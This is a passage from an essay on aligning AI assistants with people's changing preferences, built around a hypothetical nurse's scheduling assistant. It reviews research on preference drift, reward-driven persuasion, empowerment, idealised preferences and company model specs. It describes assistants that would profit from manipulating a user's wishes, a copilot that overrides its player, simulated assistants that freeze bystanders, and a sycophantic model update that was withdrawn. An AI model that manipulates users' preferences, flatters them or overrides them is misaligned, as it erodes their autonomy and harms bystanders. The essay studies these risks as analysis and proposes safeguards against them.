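Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant and 60 dimensions of values. As α rose, people fell further behind and did worse. With a higher α, they also took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run, a large change came at step 30 of 150. People with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with an α of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

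They describe the second group as trapped, but in the simplest version of the equations the trap is only a long delay. If conditions stop changing, the estimate catches up with the person and the pull disappears. For a single person with the default settings, the remaining gap eventually shrinks each step by 5 per cent without the assistant's pull, by 2.2 per cent when α is 0.1 and by 0.8 per cent when α is 0.5. The lag becomes permanent only if conditions keep changing.

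In the model, social influence helped people when their values fluctuated a lot at random, because averaging with their neighbours cancelled some of the noise. But very strong social influence erased useful differences. If +1 is best for one group and −1 is best for an equally large group, both end up near 0. In stable conditions this happens whatever the value of α, so the assistants don't cause it.

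In an extension of the model, institutions also respond to people's values, so when people change slowly, their institutions do too. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions respond to people's values as fast as people respond to conditions, change proceeds at 50 per cent of its outside pace when α is 0, 33 per cent when it is 0.1 and 14 per cent when it is 0.5.

### What a model without human data can show

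None of these figures comes from measuring people. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady change, total error always rises with α, so the best α is as close to zero as possible. This result depends on their model's assumptions that α only pulls people towards their past and doesn't affect how well the assistant carries out delegated tasks. If consistency also helped Nadia keep a promise to herself, the best α might be higher.

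The model also assumes that moving towards E is good for people. Suppose the hospital cuts staff, and the nurses who get on best are those who stop wanting evenings off. Under the model, Nadia's adaptation would count as a success and her assistant's memory of what she used to want would count as a harm. But that memory might remind her to object. Tomašev and colleagues accept this limit and give the erosion of human rights protections as an example of a harmful shift that people could resist by holding on to old values.

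Tomašev and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI changed people's views. In one, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In the other, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, with effects lasting at least two months. Both experiments moved people towards a different view, whereas α describes a pull back towards their own earlier one. To measure that pull, researchers could give some users an assistant with a year-old profile and others one with a current profile, then compare how their values develop. The model is mainly useful for deciding what such a study should record, because the lag depends on the ratio of α to λ, and neither frequent use nor an accurate profile shows that the assistant is doing no harm.

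### Remedies and what they cost

A developer could train the assistant to consider only the near future. In Nadia's example, four weeks of persuasion produce a higher total rating only when the system counts at least seven weeks, so a system that counted six would not try to persuade her. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a person whose preferences can change once, irreversibly. If the system can earn a higher average real-time reward after the change than it could before, influencing the person becomes the best policy once the system looks far enough ahead.

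Short horizons also prevent useful planning, such as keeping Tuesdays clear for a course that starts in the spring, and they encourage influence whose harms appear later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Another option is to subtract points for changing people's wishes, as Carroll and co-authors proposed for recommender systems in 2022. The assistant gains 136 points over a year by changing Nadia's wishes, so a one-off penalty of 200 would prevent it. Over ten years it gains 1,540 points, so the same penalty would fail. A penalty of more than 3 points for every week in which her wishes remain altered would work over any period. But the developer has to estimate what she would have wanted without the assistant, and the penalty applies equally to changes she would welcome.

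The assistant could instead update faster. If α is 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts Nadia's lag from 0.24 to 0.08. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make the system oscillate, which might happen if the assistant rebuilt its model of her preferences after every bad shift. They also consider lowering α automatically whenever a person's values are far from what conditions require. No assistant can observe that distance directly, so developers would have to estimate it from other signals. Neither change removes the incentive to influence people, and if an assistant had talked Nadia out of wanting free evenings, faster updating would only make it record the new preference sooner.

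To govern how preferences develop, Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on what a system may do while it tries to improve people's lives. One of them, bounded influence, limits how far a person's expected preferences may differ from those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. The limit applies both to each step and to the total over time. Because this formula compares averages, it can miss some kinds of influence. If an assistant were equally likely to make Nadia love nights or hate them, her expected preference might not change. Carroll and colleagues' definition would cover this case because it compares whole probability distributions.

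The other constraints cover some of the gaps. Epistemic integrity forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out feeding Bob false conspiracy theories but not sending Nadia a stream of true messages about night-shift pay. Reflective endorsement requires that people would not regret the outcome by the end, but Bob has no regrets by then, so this constraint is not enough on its own. Under the remaining two, systems should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values and should keep options open when preferences are unclear. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the baseline and the methods of measurement for others to choose.

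### Could anyone measure whether a change was legitimate?

Every remedy has to allow some changes and prevent others. Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change. On her account, designers can fail by building systems that change people's values illegitimately or that prevent legitimate changes. A chatbot that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would be the first kind of failure, and an assistant that kept treating Nadia as the person she was five years ago could be the second.

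Researchers could measure several things that bear on legitimacy. Suppose a hospital randomly gives half its nurses an assistant that comments on night shifts and the other half one that only lists them. If the first group comes to like nights more than the second, the comments caused the difference. The researchers could check whether the comments were accurate and whether the nurses knew the assistant might influence them. They could also tell the nurses what had happened, switch the comments off for two months and see who kept the new preference.

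If the nurses lost a preference once they learned about the influence on it, that would be strong evidence that the influence wasn't legitimate. Keeping the preference would be weaker evidence that it was, since preferences produced by manipulation can also survive disclosure. Asking for consent beforehand would help, but people can't always judge a change in advance. Nadia might refuse to try the children's ward, be sent there anyway and later be glad she went.

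Preventing legitimate change is harder to detect, because researchers have to look for something that didn't happen. They could compare nurses who have an assistant with nurses who don't, and count how many in each group change their minds about working nights over several years. If fewer of the nurses with assistants changed, the assistants might have held them to their old preferences or protected them from pressure on the ward. The researchers would need to find out why the other nurses changed their minds, and decide which of those reasons were good.

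## Should an assistant follow present wishes, better-informed ones, or help people reconsider?

Nadia's assistant has to do something each time an offer arrives, so it can't wait until researchers learn to measure legitimate change. Suppose she has told it to accept night shifts as they come up. It can do as she asks, act on her idealised preference (what she would want if she knew the facts and felt no pressure), or help her find out what she wants and leave the decision to her. How well each policy works depends on why she gave the instruction.

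| Why she accepts nights | Do as she asks | Act on her idealised preference | Help her find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the work | Accepts, and she is content | Accepts, and she is content | Asks questions she didn't need, then accepts |
| Colleagues are watching | Books shifts she would rather refuse | Declines, and leaves her to explain it to her colleagues | Gives her a private way to decline |
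| She has stopped wanting free evenings | Keeps the rota that shaped her wishes | Depends on what the idealised Nadia has experienced | Offers some free evenings to try |

If an assistant does as a worker asks, it needs no theory about why she asked, and she can withdraw the instruction. But if she gave the instruction while a colleague was watching, the assistant would keep acting on a choice she made under momentary pressure. Acting on what she would want if she were better informed and free of pressure would fix that, but it would be paternalistic, because the assistant would be overriding or steering her choice for her own good. Helping her work out what she wants leaves her in charge but takes up her time, and an assistant that reopened the question before every shift would also be putting pressure on her.

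### True preferences and ideal advisers

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's true preferences from the manifest preferences they show in their behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. If Nadia accepts a shift because she wrongly thinks it pays double, her true preference may be to decline it. Harsanyi wanted to add up everyone's preferences to judge what is best for society, so he also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy or malice, even well-informed ones.

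A fully informed person can have different needs from an ordinary one. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of himself and his situation, would want the ordinary Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. The answer is clear fluids. Similarly, a Nadia who knew all the research on shift work wouldn't need a talk about it, but she might want the actual Nadia to go.

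Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to a future superintelligent machine. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". He proposed that the machine serve the volition of humankind, meaning what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent.

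He used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

Telling Nadia what a shift really pays involves almost no distance, because she would agree at once that she wanted the correct figure, while predicting who she would be after a different career involves a lot. Yudkowsky thought that distance, muddle and spread should weigh much more heavily against steering people towards a specific future than against warning them off one. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the machine should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down.

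Yudkowsky did not recommend this method for everyday help. He argued that friends should not extrapolate each other's wishes past the point where the other person would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky thought that a machine powerful enough to grant a fatal wish needed different precautions. Nadia's assistant is much more like the friend. It infers her wishes from a few dozen shifts, and the hospital that owns it may have its own reasons to interfere.

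### Which idealised Nadia?

A person's better-informed preferences can depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose Nadia starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (she wants only nights) to 1 (she wants only free evenings). Two months of free evenings would move her halfway from wherever she is to 1, and two months on a quiet, well-staffed night ward would move her halfway to 0. If she has the evenings first, she moves to 0.75 and then to 0.375, so she ends up preferring nights. If she has the quiet ward first, she moves to 0.25 and then to 0.625, so she ends up preferring evenings. She knows the same things in both cases. Averaging the two results gives 0.5, where she started, so the assistant still can't tell which she would prefer.

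A person's better-informed wishes also depend on how they are informed. A nurse who prefers night shifts because she has adapted to her circumstances might still want them after learning facts about sleep and pay, but might change her mind after experiencing free evenings. The designer's choice between these methods therefore largely determines which preference the assistant attributes to her.

The philosopher David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one mind could hold all the information. Some lives can be known only by living them, so the idealised person would have to try each in turn. But some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Someone who has spent years in a city cannot find out what it is like to have known only a closed religious community. The idealised person could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories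 at the end, but it is unclear why her final comparison should be reliable. Sobel also worries that such a superior being might see an ordinary life the way we see severe brain damage, and conclude that it was not worth living.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions whether a fully informed version of a person would have authority over the actual one. She argues that how a person responds to information depends on her personality, and that absorbing so much of it would change that personality. A fully informed Nadia might have little in common with Nadia as she is now, who could fairly ask why this stranger's opinion should decide her rota.

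If the assistant acted on its estimate of what an idealised Nadia would want, against what Nadia herself says, it would override her even if the estimate were correct. Errors in the estimate would also be hard to correct, because the assistant could explain away her objections and nobody can question the idealised Nadia.

These objections are much weaker against small corrections of fact. Nobody needs complete information to see that Fred wants the box with the diamond in it. Idealised preferences are therefore most reliable in such cases, but the assistant also has least need to act on them without asking, because it can usually just tell the person the relevant fact. Once Nadia knows that the shift pays the normal rate, she can decide for herself.

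### Ways of helping someone find out

How the assistant can help depends on the problem. If Nadia might be mistaken about the facts, it could show her what each shift pays after tax, how much rest she will get before the next one, and whether she has a right to refuse. Choosing which facts to show also influences her, so the assistant should include those that favour nights and let her ask for more. If colleagues are pressuring her, it could give her a private place to answer. If her tastes have adapted to her circumstances, it could suggest a trial of free evenings. Before the trial, Nadia could write down what would make it a success, then compare that with how she feels at the end.

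Questions work best when they don't suggest an answer. If the assistant asks Nadia, "What would you miss if you stopped working nights?", it should also ask what she would gain. If it suspects that her preference has adapted to her circumstances, it can discuss its evidence with her, as Khader recommends for aid workers. It should then record her answer and raise the matter again only if something changes.

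The best evidence for this kind of help comes from medicine. Hospitals give patients decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or web pages that set out the options and ask patients what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, a Cochrane review updated by Stacey and co-authors in 2024, combined 209 trials with more than 100,000 participants. People who used the aids knew more about their options and more often chose one that matched what they said they valued. Because the match is with stated values, the aids could help Nadia act on an adapted wish without revealing that she has adapted it.

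AI can also support group discussion, which matters if Nadia would like fewer nights only on the condition that everyone had fewer. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political or social question. A language model drafted group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them and picked the one with the broadest support. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants' views often moved closer together, and participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

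That is a modest advantage, and helping people agree is a different goal from helping them understand what they want. A system that predicts what people will endorse could produce a statement that every nurse on a ward accepts because they have all adapted to the same rota. A newer system might write better statements than the early one used in the trial, but that wouldn't change what the trial measured.

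A chatbot can play a role something like that of Railton's adviser. In *Future You* (2024), Pataranutaporn and co-authors had young adults talk to a simulation of themselves at 60, in a study with 344 participants. Those who used it reported less anxiety and a stronger connection with their future selves. But the simulation's memories of the intervening years were made up, so they gave no information about how the participants' lives would go. The study measured how people felt but did not follow them to see whether they made choices they were later glad of.

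### A coach that aims to become unnecessary

Constant help can leave people less able to manage alone. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coach to avoid this in simulated drone racing. The coach combines its own commands with the learner's:

executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

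When λ is 1, the coach flies the drone, and when it is 0, the learner flies alone. The coach keeps adjusting λ based on the drone's position and the learner's apparent skill, and sometimes lets the learner make a mistake that will teach them something.

The learner wants good laps now and would willingly rely on the coach to get them, but the coach aims for the learner to fly well without it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat coaching as a game between players with different goals, unlike an assistance game, in which the players share a goal. They trained the coach on simulated learners whose skill changed after successes and failures, then tested it with 33 people. After 40 minutes of training, lap times had fallen by 27.9 per cent on average with their coach, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 per cent with two other coaching methods.

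Nadia's assistant could have a similar aim. A developer might switch it off and measure how well she understands her options or how easily she can refuse a shift. But while everyone in the drone study agreed that a faster lap was better, no equivalent measure shows that Nadia has come to want the right things. An assistant that coaches her preferences could easily end up training her to want what its designers want.

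### Widening what a person can do

Another approach is to give people more control over what happens to them without guessing what they will do with it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built assistants on a quantity called empowerment. It measures how much a person's actions determine what happens later:

empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A)

S is the state of the world some steps from now, A is the sequence of actions the person takes until then, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before anyone knows what she does, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once her actions are known. "Largest possible" means the calculation takes the highest value across all the ways she might choose her actions.

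If Nadia can bring about any of four rotas next week, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the assistant gets her the right to swap shifts and she can then bring about any of eight, it rises to 3 bits. If the manager picks one of the eight at random, regardless of what she asks for, her empowerment is zero.

Du and colleagues compared this with inferring a person's goal. In their simulation, blocks trap a person on a grid, and the assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. These are the results over 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre.

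| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither moved again. The empowerment assistant was slower but never failed this way.

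Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with an AI copilot that could change their controls but could not see the landing site. Calculating empowerment took too long for a live game, so they used a faster substitute, the variety of places the lander could reach from its present state. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for this variety, compared with 17 per cent when it did not. With the bonus, the copilot learned to steady the craft. But when the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

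The hovering shows a general weakness of the formula, since people often want to use up their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and co-authors, gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. The formula also weights every distinguishable outcome equally, so a choice among eight night wards is worth 3 bits and a choice between a night shift and a free evening is worth 1. An assistant that maximised the total would offer Nadia the eight wards instead.

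### Empowerment in larger tasks

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actual pattern of actions affects what happens later. This is easier to estimate from observation than the effect of everything the person could do. Myers and co-authors proved that, with a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment also raises a guaranteed minimum for the average reward people earn. The proof assumes that people can eventually reach every state and that their goals are spread evenly over the possibilities.

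They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a program that imitated human players rather than with real people. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant helped the cook earn an average score of 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred a reward function and 69 for one that moved at random. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 6.0, in the same order.

Under the changed definition, if Nadia always accepts in a given situation, her answer there carries no information and her effective empowerment over it is zero. This is true whether she loves working nights and could refuse at any time or has no power to refuse. An assistant that maximised this measure might prefer situations in which she behaves less predictably, even if they don't make her freer.

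*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which often start a program correctly and then guess wrong about a design decision. The assistant learns to write only the predictable part and then stop. During training, a language model estimates how likely each next piece of a human-written program is, and the method keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 50 per cent and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the combined probability is 65 per cent after three pieces and 19 per cent after four, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

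In one study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent less of the accepted text. With a simulated programmer, its success rate on difficult problems was nearly three times that of an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

A scheduling assistant built this way would fill in Nadia's forms and leave the decisions to her, as long as her decisions were hard to predict. But she accepts 80 per cent of offers, so the probability that she accepts three in a row is 51 per cent. With the same threshold, the assistant would accept three shifts on her behalf before stopping to ask. It would do so even if she accepts only because colleagues are watching, since pressure can make people very predictable. Nadia may also mind a great deal who accepts a routine shift, whereas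 programmers rarely mind who types the routine parts of their code.

### Whose options?

Some of the eight rotas that Nadia can bring about may leave Ruth with every Saturday night. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by simulating a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid, with the assistant trained to help only the user. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how many left the bystander with less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

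| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no incentive to harm the bystander. In one layout, it stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving the box would not have helped the user. The 96 per cent figure came from an assistant that repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, whereas the empowerment calculation already allowed for a bystander who moves at random.

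The percentages count how often the bystander lost control, not how much, and the comparison with a random assistant is a weak standard. The results still show that avoiding guesses about the user's goal doesn't protect anyone else. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The change also reduced the user's reward. Somebody therefore has to decide how much Ruth's options count against Nadia's, and neither nurse's assistant is neutral.

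### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies have begun to write down how their assistants should handle conflicts between what users ask for and what is good for them. The January 2026 edition of *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. It tells Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goal behind it. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and give weight to their long-term flourishing. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy.

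The constitution applies a test of idealised preference to dependence, under which relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code therefore doesn't have to be taught how to write it. This is idealisation over a short distance, in Yudkowsky's sense, because the user can say whether Claude's guess is right.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Model Spec as a framework for following instructions, resolving conflicts and respecting users' freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced the earlier, February 2025 edition, which balances users' autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm. Under that edition, the assistant was supposed to point out briefly when a conversation seemed to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, then respect the user's decision. According to OpenAI's *Model Release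 Notes*, the revision of 18 August 2026 clarified the guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. None of the main changes listed there concerns conflicts between a user's request and longer-term goals.

If Nadia asked for a sixth night in a row, both documents would have the assistant mention the risk to her and leave the choice with her. They differ in emphasis. Anthropic gives her wellbeing a weight of its own and relies on Claude's judgement, while OpenAI's rule is closer to a procedure in which the assistant raises the concern and then defers. The hospital complicates both approaches because it deploys the assistant. Anthropic lets such businesses restrict what Claude does but not turn it against its users' basic interests, and OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, within limits OpenAI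 sets. The hospital could probably have either assistant list night shifts first, and Nadia might never find out.

A written rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that training is difficult and that Claude's outputs might not always match the document. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, but two months later the company had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested also increased inappropriate agreement much more in some models than in others, a difference that readers could not have predicted from the rules.

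Researchers could test the rules on autonomy by giving each model hundreds of requests like Nadia's and changing one detail at a time, such as whether the message mentions a watching colleague or whether the choice is permanent. They would then count how often the model complied, warned, asked a question or refused. Simulated requests would show whether a model distinguishes the cases, but researchers would need a months-long trial with real users to find out whether its questions help people.

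### When asking is not enough

John Stuart Mill gives the classic case for doing more than asking in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, and the man is neither a child nor delirious, others should warn him and let him decide. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. It allows interference only long enough to make sure a choice is informed and voluntary.

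An assistant that can't reach someone in time has to weigh how easily she could undo its decision. Let *q* be the chance that she would want the action, *g* what she gains if she does, and *c* what it costs her if she doesn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when qg is greater than (1 − q)c, which means when:

q > c/(g + c)

Suppose Nadia is asleep and the offer of a shift expires in an hour. The shift would be worth 10 to her if she wanted it. If she could cancel it in the morning at a loss of 1, the assistant should accept when it is more than 9 per cent sure that she would want it. If she couldn't cancel and would lose 10 by working an unwanted shift, the assistant should be more than 50 per cent sure. For a permanent transfer that would also be worth 10 if she wanted it, but would mean a loss of 100 if she didn't, it should be more than 91 per cent sure.

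A decision is reversible only if the person will feel able to reverse it. If colleagues would see Nadia cancel, there might be an even chance that she would keep a shift she didn't want. The expected loss from a mistake would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5, and the threshold would rise from 9 to 35 per cent. The estimate of *q* also comes from the same doubtful record. So the formula supports preferring steps that she can easily undo in private, but it doesn't justify ignoring an instruction she has already given.

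An assistant can interfere more when a choice could harm other people, because preventing that harm isn't paternalism. A nurse on her sixth night in a row may give a patient the wrong dose, however sincerely she wants the shift. The assistant can refuse to book it and tell her why. The hospital or a regulator should set a limit that applies to every nurse, so that Nadia can see it and argue against it. The assistant shouldn't have to work out a new limit each time from its estimate of how tired she is.

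Signs of coercion give an assistant reason to doubt an instruction. If the ward manager has threatened to end Nadia's contract unless she works nights, her "yes" is poor evidence of consent, and the assistant has good reason to pause, check with her privately and tell her where she can get help. Declining on her behalf is harder to justify, because she would have to face the manager the next morning and knows better than the assistant what the manager might do. Unless there is an immediate danger that she can't respond to, the assistant should help her prepare a refusal and let her decide whether to send it.

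## Are preferences the right thing to align AI with?

A limit on consecutive night shifts applies to Nadia whether she wants it or not, so an assistant that enforces it is following a rule instead of her preferences. Some critics think that most good assistance works this way and that preferences were the wrong target from the start. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

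1. People's behaviour is well modelled as an approximate attempt to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as it can.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

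They describe these as a cluster of views, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

### The case against each thesis

They dispute the first thesis, arguing that people's errors follow patterns the noisy choice model leaves out. They suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. An assistant built this way would give more weight to a shift Nadia accepted after a day's thought than to one she accepted in ten seconds.

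They also argue that reasons and values, such as honesty or health, are more basic than preferences. A preference is only an ordering that people construct from them. An assistant that knows only the ordering can't tell how Nadia would rank an option she has never faced. A standard reward function also adds up scores one step at a time, so it can't easily represent her wish to keep a promise she made in March unless the designer included that promise in the description of every later state.

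Expected utility theory, the standard in the second thesis, is often too hard to follow exactly, because many utility functions have no efficient method for maximising them. The theory is also little help in predicting what a machine will do, since even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function. It gives people a way to satisfy their preferences but no way to judge which preferences are acceptable.

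Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the third thesis fails once an assistant works with someone for years. The person's preferences change and conflict, and the goal of matching them doesn't determine which ones the assistant should match. They still think reward learning suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people will readily trade quality against cost.

The fourth thesis has a theorem behind it. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every person and the machine meet the conditions for having a utility function, and the machine prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

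U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and the answers that developers collect may measure something other than these utilities. In a hypothetical example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot should generate them. The researchers also doubt that any company or government able to build a machine that served everyone impartially would have reason to do so, and they fear the power it would give its creators.

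### Options that a person cannot rank

Their example of a hard choice is emigration. Suppose Nadia can't say whether it would be better to stay in a democracy where she risks severe poverty or move to a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. If we score each option for freedom and then security, staying is (9, 2) and moving is (2, 9).

If she valued staying and moving equally, any improvement to one would make her prefer it. Suppose the new country adds a slightly better flat, which makes moving (2, 9.5). She prefers moving with the flat to moving without it, but she still can't rank either against staying. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give staying and moving the same number, and moving with the better flat would then get a higher number than staying. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale measures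 them. Preferences are incomplete when there is some pair of options that a person neither ranks nor regards as equal.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that indecision can also arise because two options may be too close in value to tell apart. Greatly improving one option can help to separate the two causes. If Nadia can't detect differences smaller than some amount σ, then any two options she can't separate are at most σ apart, and improving one by more than 2σ must make it the clear winner. If even a free house leaves her undecided, closeness is a poor explanation, unless comparing freedom with security is much harder than comparing two flats.

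Some decision theorists think incomplete preferences are irrational because other people could exploit anyone who has them. Nadia can't rank staying and moving, even if staying would leave her with £100 less. She might therefore swap staying for moving, then swap moving for staying with £100 less, and end up where she began but £100 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that she is safe if she never accepts anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down staying with the £100 when she chose to move, so she would refuse to stay without it.

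Incomplete preferences might make an AI assistant safer. Suppose an assistant can earn 9 points a week when Nadia asks it to find shifts, and 4 when she asks it to find free evenings. If it adds up points across both requests, it gains by persuading her to ask for shifts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should compare two outcomes only if she makes the same requests at the same times in both. It would then try to do well at whatever she asked, with no reason to steer her towards one request. They say it is still unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

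### Which utility function, or whether there is one

In an assistance game, the machine starts out uncertain about which utility function a person has. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that this is different from being uncertain whether she has one at all. The standard game can't represent the second kind of uncertainty, because every hypothesis the machine considers is a utility function.

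The difference affects what the assistant does. Suppose Nadia is undecided, and the assistant sees her choose to stay half the time and to move the other half. Using the noisy choice model, it infers that the two options have equal utility for her, and it becomes more certain of this with each observation. The new country then offers a subsidy worth 0.5 units of utility. With β = 1, the assistant predicts that she will choose to move 62 per cent of the time, and it recommends moving, although she is as undecided as before.

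*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* tries to build incomplete preferences into assistance games, starting by letting the person keep more than one option. In one example, a simulated person has two utility functions. Given one option that scores 7.25 and 1.79 and another that scores 9.47 and 3.05, she keeps only the second, which is better on both. When the second is instead paired with an option that scores 9.1 and 8.88, she keeps both, since each is better on one function. From 100 choices of this kind, the learner recovered the shape of both functions, though its designers had told it that there were two. If Nadia could answer this way, her indecision about emigrating would no longer look like error to the learner.

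This partly answers Spizzirri, since a machine can now represent someone who has no complete ranking. But Spizzirri argues that keeping several options open only delays the problem. The machine must still pick one when it acts, using a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision each time, and people can't make every decision.

The last of these is less of a problem for a personal assistant. Nadia will rarely have to decide whether to emigrate, so the assistant can set out both options and leave the choice to her. It is a serious problem for a system that moderates millions of posts, because free expression, safety and accuracy conflict and nobody can review every case.

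### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which they sketch as follows:

- It doesn't presume to know what someone wants, or assume that her wishes in one setting carry over to another.
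- It helps her make hard choices with good information and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.
- It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets them change without manipulating her.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

They argue that RLHF already works partly this way. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it for themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but its role determines how it should use what it learns.

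Norms can conflict, and their meaning can shift. If Nadia asks for a sixth night in a row, respect for her values may conflict with respect for her patients, and the list doesn't rank them. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant trained to get consent before it acts. Over time it builds such a rapport with users that they approve things they would never otherwise have approved. The assistant still follows the rule, but users' approval no longer protects them as it once did.

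### Who gets a say in the norms?

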